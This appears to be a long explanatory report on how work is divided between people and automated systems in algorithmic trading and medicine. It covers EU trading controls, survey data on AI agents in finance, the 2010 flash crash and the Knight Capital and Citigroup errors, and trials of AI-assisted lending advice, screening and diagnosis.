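In the EU, the law prescribes much of the division of work between people and software. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets organisational rules for investment firms that use algorithmic trading. The UK kept its own version when it left the EU. ESMA's briefing, which is not binding, explains how national regulators should supervise firms under these rules. Together with the FMSB's account, it gives roughly this picture of who decides what:

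| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which markets to trade and how much capital to risk | Senior managers and heads of trading | Before trading, with periodic reviews |
| Whether an algorithm may go live | Staff with authority to approve it, after tests | Before launch and after each material change |
| Limits that traders cannot override | Trading, risk management and compliance staff together | Before trading, with periodic reviews |
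| Price, size, timing and venue of an order | Mostly software | Continuously |
| Whether to go ahead despite a warning | The trader | When the warning appears |
| Whether to restrict or stop an algorithm | The trader in charge and independent risk staff | While it runs |

Staff approve an algorithm as it stands on a particular day, but machine learning models can change afterwards. ESMA expects firms to approve and record every material change, and considers it good practice for them to think about new tests whenever they retrain a machine learning component. It also warns about small recalibrations that nobody tests because each seems trivial. For example, an update that raises the average order size by 2% would attract little attention, but a year of such weekly updates would almost triple it. This is a particular problem for models that update on live data, as the currency dealer's do,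 because the model in use may differ greatly from the one that people approved.

The rules also require firms to test whether their systems could cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Once a year, the risk management function leads a review of the firm's algorithms and controls, and senior managers must approve the result. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and ESMA interprets this as requiring the firm to be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

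### When a person approves the order

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission.

Some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they go out. ESMA still considers this trading algorithmic unless a person determined all of the order parameters, because approving an order does not change how its parameters were determined.

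Suppose a program alerts a trader that a share looks cheap. If she chooses the quantity and price herself and sends the order by hand, the trade is not algorithmic. If she gives the order to an algorithm that splits it up over the day, the trade is algorithmic, because the algorithm chooses the timing and size of each piece. It is also algorithmic if the program proposes 5,000 shares at £4.12 and she only clicks to approve. A router that only forwards her finished order to an exchange does not make the trade algorithmic, but one that determines anything beyond the venue does.

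Even when a trader is in the loop and clicks to approve trades, the firm must have the same controls as if she were not there. According to ESMA, this is because the danger to markets comes from the parameters the algorithm has chosen.

ESMA's reading gives the words "limited or no human intervention" very little effect. One could object that they must exclude something, and that a trader who studies and sometimes amends every proposal intervenes more than a little. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls the interpretation broad and warns that it may cover seemingly basic order processing. Since the briefing is not binding, a court could read the definition more narrowly.

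On policy, though, ESMA seems to be right. A trader who must approve 300 orders an hour has 12 seconds for each, and exempting her firm because she approves each order would reward the weakest form of approval. Few firms would gain much from a narrower reading anyway because, as ESMA observes, professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception.

### Hard and soft blocks

A pre-trade control is an automatic check on an order before it reaches the market. RTS 6 prescribes five types:

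- a price collar, which rejects prices too far from a reference price
- a maximum order value
- a maximum order volume
- a maximum number of messages to a trading venue
- a throttle on how many times a strategy can repeat itself automatically

Each of these checks can catch errors that another misses. Suppose a fault in the currency dealer's pricing algorithm makes it sell €5 million at 1.0960 when the market price is 1.1000. The order passes a collar of 0.5%, which allows any price down to 1.0945, and its size is normal. Each sale loses $20,000, so 200 of them would lose $4 million. If the throttle stops the strategy after ten sales, the loss is limited to $200,000.

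A control can be a hard block or a soft block. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot dismiss it. Firms that use algorithmic trading must have hard blocks. ESMA adds that traders must not be able to get around one by changing its settings or splitting the order, and that risk management and compliance staff must take part in any change to the limit. A firm that still wants to send a blocked order needs a clear written procedure for doing so. A hard block therefore moves the decision from the trader to colleagues who do not profit from the trade.

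A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold, but she can go ahead anyway. Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them. It suggests that traders should have to take an active step to dismiss one, such as re-entering the order details. This is sensible because people who can close a warning with one click soon do so without reading it. Repeated soft blocks should also alert the staff who monitor trading.

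The checks can fail if they are applied only to the pieces of an order. Say a trader means to buy 100,000 shares but types 1,000,000. An algorithm divides this into 500 orders of 2,000 shares, each well below a limit of 50,000. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the original order as well as to its pieces, and to check the running total in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop.

The FMSB and ESMA differ a little on where to put the checks. The FMSB stresses that they should be outside the AI model, so that a faulty model cannot affect them. ESMA recommends writing hard limits into the algorithm itself where possible, so that nobody can enter an order that exceeds them. A firm can do both, but if it does only one, a separate check seems safer for models that learn, because the algorithm itself may be at fault.

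Somebody must also set the limits. A narrow price collar blocks legitimate orders on a turbulent day, and a wide one lets mistakes through. ESMA leaves the levels to each firm but expects it to justify them with data, count how often each control is triggered, and revise the levels regularly. EU regulators reviewed these controls in 2024, following a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. They found that most firms had them, but practices differed and were not always robust.

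A broker that lets clients send orders to an exchange through its systems must apply its own controls to those orders, even if the clients have controls too. Only the broker may change the settings of its controls.

### Watching the system and stopping it

RTS 6 requires firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a control function independent of the trader, such as risk management, must do this monitoring. ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as independent, nor an IT department that lacks the power and tools to challenge a trader.

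The people who monitor trading are on the loop. They can respond to an alert by cancelling orders, stopping an algorithm for one client or product, or withdrawing from a market. The European Commission's RTS 6 also requires every firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on all connected venues.

A kill switch does not undo trades. When the currency dealer's faulty algorithm stopped, it had sold €50 million and turned a holding of €35 million into a debt of €15 million. Someone must then decide whether to buy the euros back at once, buy them gradually or wait, the kind of decision the software had been making. Stopping can also cause harm. Clients who relied on the dealer's prices have to find another dealer, and if several market makers stop together, the result is the sudden withdrawal that the FMSB fears from learning agents.

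A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible under the rules. ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend the algorithm without the supplier's permission.

### How much freedom firms give AI agents

All of this applies to both conventional trading algorithms and newer AI agents, which firms can instruct in ordinary language and use for many kinds of task. The main British evidence on these agents comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents.

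DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The firms could report more than one kind of use:

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
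| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

No more than 9% expected, in the coming year, to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

The 2% amounts to about two firms, so one or two different answers would have changed it considerably. People at the other firms don't necessarily approve everything their agents do, since almost half of the firms had agents that act within predefined rules, and these may not need approval for each action. Still, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that most agents only recommended actions, which people then decided on and carried out.

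The survey also counts firms, not trades. A bank whose pricing algorithms send thousands of quotes without approval could probably say truthfully that it has no AI agent executing trades. The 9% measures how far firms trust the newer kind of software with orders, but it is a poor guide to how many orders a person has approved.

AI use in general has grown quickly, from 58% of responding firms in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of reported uses. In 2026 generative AI made up 56% of reported systems, though the two measures differ slightly. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, and that the results describe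 the participating firms, not the whole sector.

Firms were better at checking AI systems before launch than afterwards. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full-survey respondents had firm-wide policies or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews. Firms also understood their own systems better than those they bought. According to Lewis Silkin, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did for other companies' systems. These figures cover every use of AI, including office work, and trading desks may do better. But a firm that moved its agents from office work into trading would have to monitor them in real time and take full responsibility for them, whoever built them.

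### Banks, hedge funds and their customers

Several of the largest firms, including the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater, do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's summary of a *Financial Times* report of 13 November 2026.

This is hard to reconcile with the FMSB's observation that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, unless "AI" has a narrow meaning here. Most likely, these firms do not let a general-purpose AI system choose what to buy or sell. They could still use machine learning heavily in forecasts and let algorithms place orders on their own. The policy shows who chooses the trades, but gives little indication of how much those choices depend on a model's forecast.

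Other parts of the industry have gone further. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports on a survey by Hong Kong's securities regulator in July and August 2026, which covered 20 large financial institutions and 78 affiliated companies. Of the respondents, 30% used AI agents and 25% were running pilots. Some agents did trading-related work, with varying degrees of autonomy. The regulator wants people to remain accountable and able to intervene, but it prefers controls that fit an agent's powers and possible impact over a rule requiring a person to approve every action.

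Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly said it is "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. She said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly. She thought new rules might be necessary, possibly including a way to halt trading across a whole market.

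In a speech summarised by Legal 500, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, argued that people have long delegated decisions to others, and that the risk of the delegate pursuing different aims is just as old. He did not call for new regulation. The comparison with human delegation fits a hedge fund quite well, since its investors already hand their money to managers and do not approve trades. It fits less well where an agent makes decisions faster and in greater numbers than any human delegate could.

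Retail customers may also want to delegate. A survey for the FCA in April 2026 covered more than 5,000 people with British bank accounts, and 20% said they would be likely to use financial AI that acts autonomously within goals set in advance. Their answers are weak evidence of what they will do with their savings. Ordinary savers who let an agent trade would choose the goal and the budget, much as senior managers do at a bank, but they would have no risk department, no independent colleague watching the orders, and perhaps no limits except those the broker imposes.

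Under EU rules for professionals, if one market participant's algorithm initiates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading and responsible for the controls. If regulators applied the same reasoning to savers, a broker that accepted orders from customers' AI agents would itself have to supply the hard blocks, live monitoring and kill switch.

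## Do people catch errors and improve decisions in trading?

Hard blocks, live monitoring and kill switches have to work when trading goes wrong, and regulators have examined several such days minute by minute. In the three cases below, the trouble came from conventional automated trading or a person's typing mistake, and none involved machine learning. They are still useful evidence because firms use the same kinds of limits and the same monitoring staff for models that learn.

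### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's algorithm aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went.

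An algorithm following such a rule sells faster as trading volume rises. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, it sells about 900 in the next. If frightened traders push the volume to 30,000, it sells about 2,700, even though there may be fewer willing buyers.

The main account of the day is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. According to the passages that Mother Jones (2010) quotes, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. In the same period, investors with a lasting reason to sell sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those with a lasting reason to buy bought only about 50,000. The algorithm's sales were larger than the difference between these two amounts.

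At 2:45:28 software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, paused the market for five seconds. The software is meant to break chains of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. During the pause, traders can submit new orders for the exchange to match against those already waiting, according to the industry body FIA. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices stabilised.

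No person decided to pause the market, and the five-second pause was barely long enough for anyone to read a screen and click. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the rally that followed. The company is judging its own safeguard, though the timing supports its claim. The recovery was incomplete. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. The recovery also did not depend on anyone at the fund company. Its algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

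A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45. When many firms withdraw from a market at once, orders can be matched with stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a penny that market makers post only to satisfy their duty to quote. The regulators concluded, in a passage quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), that a market-wide pause can help by giving people time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. A pause by the exchange stops sellers as well as buyers, while a firm that switches itself off only leaves the market with one fewer buyer.

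### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces Knight's accident to a feature of its order router that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The feature had counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test the feature again.

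In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for the old feature. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch started the old feature on that server, which kept sending orders because it could not detect that the customers' orders were already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning, and lost more than $460 million.

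Knight's staff had two chances to notice the problem. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and the error. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits or issue warnings, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing position came from.

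Engineers then searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started the old feature on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies if their losses passed a limit.

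The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks.

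The trader did check the size. But a data feed was down and the software had set the unit price to −1, so the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, close enough to the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's supervisor of large banks, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without scrolling down. A warning near the bottom concerned the total value of the basket, but it gave no figure because of the missing data. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

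The automatic controls stopped most of the basket in stages:

| What happened to the orders | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Controls suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| No automatic control stopped them | 42 | about $25bn |

Citigroup's New York trading desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. Its European desk had no such block, and the FCA found that one would have cancelled every order. Another control, which suspended trading in a stock after a sharp price move, was too loose. Staff had raised its trigger from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

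Two teams should have noticed the orders. The first normally watched clients' orders and was covering for the usual monitoring desk, which was on leave. It did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, although it spent part of that time phoning other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The second team emailed the first at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

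The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader opened a separate risk system, expecting a position of about $1.1 billion in the bank's favour. It showed the bank $800 million short, and the figure was growing fast. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen by more than 4%. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of almost £62 million.

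In 14 minutes, the execution algorithm had sold less than 1% of the orders it received because it was spreading the sales over the whole day. This ordinary design choice gave a person time to act, which Knight's router did not, and probably prevented a much larger loss.

Citigroup then added a basket limit of $4 billion. That is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so an order with one extra zero would still pass. The bank also tightened its limits on single stocks, but an error of that size might well trigger only a soft warning.

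### Emergencies and slower decisions

These cases show what people needed in order to help, but not how often people catch trading errors, because a mistake that a colleague spots in time rarely leads to a public investigation. The Citigroup trader caught the error using a figure from a separate system, after a check on the order screen had failed. Knight's staff saw that something was wrong, but they had no rule to disconnect the system before investigating. In fast trading, the evidence favours setting automatic limits that act within seconds and giving people the authority to stop a system before they understand the fault.

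None of this shows whether a fund manager with a week to study a case should overrule a model's forecast. That depends on whether the manager's judgement adds anything to the forecast.

### Bankers with the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this with a large German savings bank. They trained a neural network on about a million past personal loans that predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time on loans outside its training data. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans as possible investments for the bank's customers. They gave a risk rating and a recommendation, then saw the model's risk rating and could revise both. The researchers paid them for correct recommendations.

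The bankers' final recommendations matched the model's in 70% of cases and were correct about three percentage points less often, a difference that chance could easily explain. Each recommendation was yes or no, so one side was right whenever the two disagreed, and the bankers must have been right in about 45% of the disagreements. The bankers changed some of the advice without making it reliably better or worse, though 27 bankers and 24 loans are too few to rule out a modest effect.

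In the second stage, the researchers recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. Each customer could invest 100 euros in each of ten loans, and a lottery decided whose choices would pay out for real. Customers decided once alone and once after receiving advice. The researchers randomly labelled the advice as coming from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker, although that last banker had also used the AI.

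Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved than when it came from the AI alone. The gap was 21 points for riskier loans and too small to distinguish from chance for safer ones. Customers followed the banker about as often whether or not they knew of the AI, so they do not seem to have valued the combination of banker and AI in itself.

Yang and colleagues estimate that customers with a banker in the loop earned 45% more on their final decisions. The estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of payoffs, which gives heavy weight to near-total losses, so it does not mean that the average customer earned 45% more euros. The gain also depended on good advice, which was right on seven of the ten loans. Customers followed the advice more when it carried a banker's name, but the name was no sign that the advice had improved. The researchers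 warn that the same trust could hurt customers when a model is unreliable.

In an online repeat with 87 participants, both groups received identical advice and were told it was right about 70% of the time. Participants with a banker followed it in 71% of cases, and those without a banker in 65%. The raw difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it is in the same direction as the field result.

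### Following advice halfway

Investors often follow a recommendation only in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, both produced by OpenAI models from the same product data, and could revise their choice.

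The researchers placed every portfolio on a line, with the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. The average positions of the two groups differed by 0.37. The difference would have been 1 if everyone had copied the advice and 0 if everyone had ignored it. About 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and most of them moved in the recommended direction, by about half the suggested amount.

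The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, but the two groups' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, did not detectably differ. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference either. The experiment measured how far a model can shift the risk people take, but every participant received AI advice, so it could not test whether they would have done better without it. Choi and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Rossi and Utkus (2024), in which automated portfolio managers improved investors' diversification and risk-adjusted performance. Those services often made the decisions themselves, so people had fewer chances to follow the advice only partly.

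Giving an analyst's forecast and a model's equal weight can be worse than following the model completely. Suppose that a model's forecasts of profit growth typically miss by 2 percentage points and an analyst's by 4, that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. The best mixture gives the model 80% of the weight and misses by about 1.8 points, less than either alone. An even split misses by about 2.2 points, which is worse than the model alone.

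People do not seem to weight their own forecasts against an algorithm's well. According to Choi and colleagues, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found that decision-makers who combined the two barely adjusted the weights to how informative each forecast was. This suggests that a firm should combine the forecasts by formula, with weights based on their past errors, instead of asking analysts to adjust the model's figure using their own judgment.

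### Funds run by rules and funds run by people

Comparisons of whole funds cover far more money and time than the experiments, but are much less controlled. *Man vs. machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compares discretionary hedge funds, whose managers choose the trades, with systematic ones, which follow rules with little or no daily intervention. It concludes that their adjusted performance was similar from 1996 to 2014. Harvey has advised the hedge fund company Man Group since 2005.

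LeCompte's *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?* covers 9,137 funds. Among funds that invest in shares, systematic ones earned 1.1% a year and discretionary ones 1.2%, after fees and after subtracting the return explained by exposure to common market risks. Among macro funds, which bet on things like interest rates and currencies, systematic ones earned 4.9% and discretionary ones 1.6%. On these figures, "similar" fairly describes the share funds but not the macro funds.

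Funds that follow fixed rules are also distinct from those that use machine learning. According to a summary by The Evidence-Based Investor, Chen and Ren (2022) counted only 15 American mutual funds that used machine learning to pick stocks, compared with 300 that used fixed quantitative rules and 611 that relied mainly on human judgement. The 15 funds' performance was indistinguishable from the market's in 25 of the 26 months to December 2019. With so few funds over so short a period, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

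It is also hard to identify which funds use AI. In a newer study, Chen, Sialm and Xu counted a hedge fund as AI-driven if its strategy description mentioned techniques for applying AI, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*. But a fund can advertise AI that it seldom uses, or use AI without saying so. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoid this problem by comparing funds' holdings with the signals of a neural network they built. SMU's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (2025) reports their finding that funds need both technical sophistication and trading skill to use machine learning. But holdings show only whether a manager traded in line with such signals, not whether the manager followed a model or reached the same view unaided.

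A more direct test would start with one portfolio and vary who controls it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a step in this direction. Researchers had an AI analyst rework portfolios that people had put together and also build one itself. It did equally well both ways, so the human starting point added nothing. But the AI made the final choices in both versions, so the test did not measure what a manager would have added by rejecting some of them.

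A fund could measure whether a manager's overrides improve returns by recording the portfolio its model recommended and comparing that portfolio's return with the return of the one the manager held. But if the overrides added 1 percentage point a year on average, and the gap between the two portfolios typically swung by 5 points from year to year, it would take about 100 years of results to distinguish the manager's skill from luck with the usual degree of confidence. If the overrides added 2 points a year, it would still take about 25 years.

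## Which medical decisions stay with clinicians?

Medical researchers can often test whether human judgement helps faster than investment funds can, since a fund may need decades of returns to learn whether its manager's overrides help. A screening programme, for example, can randomly assign thousands of women to two ways of reading a scan and count the cancers found with each. Researchers have tested several ways of dividing work between clinicians and models, some of them in such trials.

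| Division of work | Example | What the model settles | What a clinician settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model advises | Software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy | Nothing | Every case |
| The model sorts | Breast screening in a Swedish trial | Whether one or two radiologists read a scan | Whether to call the woman back |
| The model decides within limits | Eye screening for people with diabetes | Whether the person needs a specialist | Diagnosis and treatment after referral |

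### Advice on each case

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video. The doctor examines each spot and decides what to do about it.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews two randomised trials of such software. In the first, with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In the second, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The gain in the first trial came mostly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed or died of bowel cancer.

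Checking this kind of advice takes little effort because the doctor only has to look at the marked spot, but checking a language model's fluent written diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why advice helps more in detection than in open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested this directly.

### When the advice is wrong

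Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the product did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
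|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group followed bad advice often enough to get most of those cases wrong. If the correct suggestions improved accuracy, the table overstates how much the incorrect ones hurt compared with working alone. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, and a system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far less accurate than those in clinical use. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but radiologists would have less reason to stay alert.

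A radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion, but has no suggestion to check when the software misses a cancer. In one study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and the researchers deliberately chose many cases on which the AI failed, so it doesn't show how large the drop would be in ordinary screening.

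Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by wrong advice from language models. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unaltered, and the other received versions with serious errors inserted in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial could not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

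Wrong advice from people can cause the same problem. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A second opinion protects a patient mainly when the second clinician forms it before hearing the first, and this is presumably also true when the first opinion comes from a model.

### Detection without the software

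A clinician who works with a model is also the fallback when it fails or is switched off. Budzyń and colleagues looked for a loss of skill at four Polish endoscopy centres by comparing colonoscopies done without detection software in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

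The difference is six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the study was not randomized and used past records from a single country. The season, a different mix of patients or an unrelated trend could account for part of the fall. The study also cannot show whether any loss lasts, or whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention. Sánchez found no other direct study of the question.

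If the result is right, the software's overall benefit depends on how often doctors work without it. Suppose the software raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points when it is on, the smaller of the two trial gains, and the rate falls 6 points below its original level when doctors who are used to the software work without it. Patients then benefit overall if doctors use the software in more than 40% of procedures, but those who have a colonoscopy when it is unavailable are worse off than before.

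### One radiologist or two

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial used software to select which mammograms needed only one reader. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software marked suspicious areas in both groups, but radiologists still decided which women to call back.

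Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round, that screening missed or that were not yet visible when she was screened.

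| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. If each examination counts as one or two readings, this means about 12% of women in the AI group still had two readers.

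The trial aimed to show that the AI arrangement did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The cancer news service ecancer reported a 12% reduction, which is the best single estimate, but chance could easily have produced it. The trial established only that the AI arrangement was no worse within the 20% margin.

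It is also unclear whether detecting the extra cancers helps the women. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. MASAI did not measure this overdiagnosis, or deaths. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Yet for every 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. If the other 1.2 were dangerous cancers caught early, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers in these women, but two years of follow-up is too short to show whether they do.

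The trial combined the sorting with the marks on the image, so it cannot separate their effects. If the software overlooks a cancer, only one reader examines the image, with no mark to point out the cancer. The overall results suggest that the gains at least made up for cancers missed this way.

Someone must also choose the score that sends a scan to a second radiologist, and a software update can change what that score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past Norwegian screening examinations, compared two versions of one product. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. With the MASAI cut-off, this update would send more of these cancers to two readers without anyone changing the rule. Both versions gave a 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers.

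Software can also add a reader instead of removing one. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading. It keeps the radiologists' judgement independent but does not reduce the number of initial readings they do. The European panel also cites two non-randomised studies in which AI-supported screening found 17% and 18% more cancers. In the first, radiologists did 34% less reading. These results are consistent with MASAI's, though differences between the women or the radiologists may have contributed to them.

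### Alerts on the ward

Hospitals also use models to decide which patients get attention first. In a trial of 243 treated patients at four American stroke centres, software that spotted blocked arteries on brain scans and messaged the treatment team cut the time to clot removal by about 11 minutes. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

The Epic Sepsis Model did much worse. It warns hospital staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. No single doctor could have worked this out, because she sees only her own patients' alerts, one at a time, and rarely learns when the model has missed a case.

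### Software that decides alone

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, software examined photographs of the eye and gave its result without a specialist checking it. The software detected 87.2% of the patients with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed beforehand for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

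Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and 200 have the disease. The software would miss about 26 of them and refer about 74 healthy people. Specialists would see around 250 patients instead of 1,000. The software decides only who needs to see a specialist, and the doctor who receives the referral can correct a false alarm. The 26 patients it misses would depend on a later screening or on noticing symptoms to be diagnosed.

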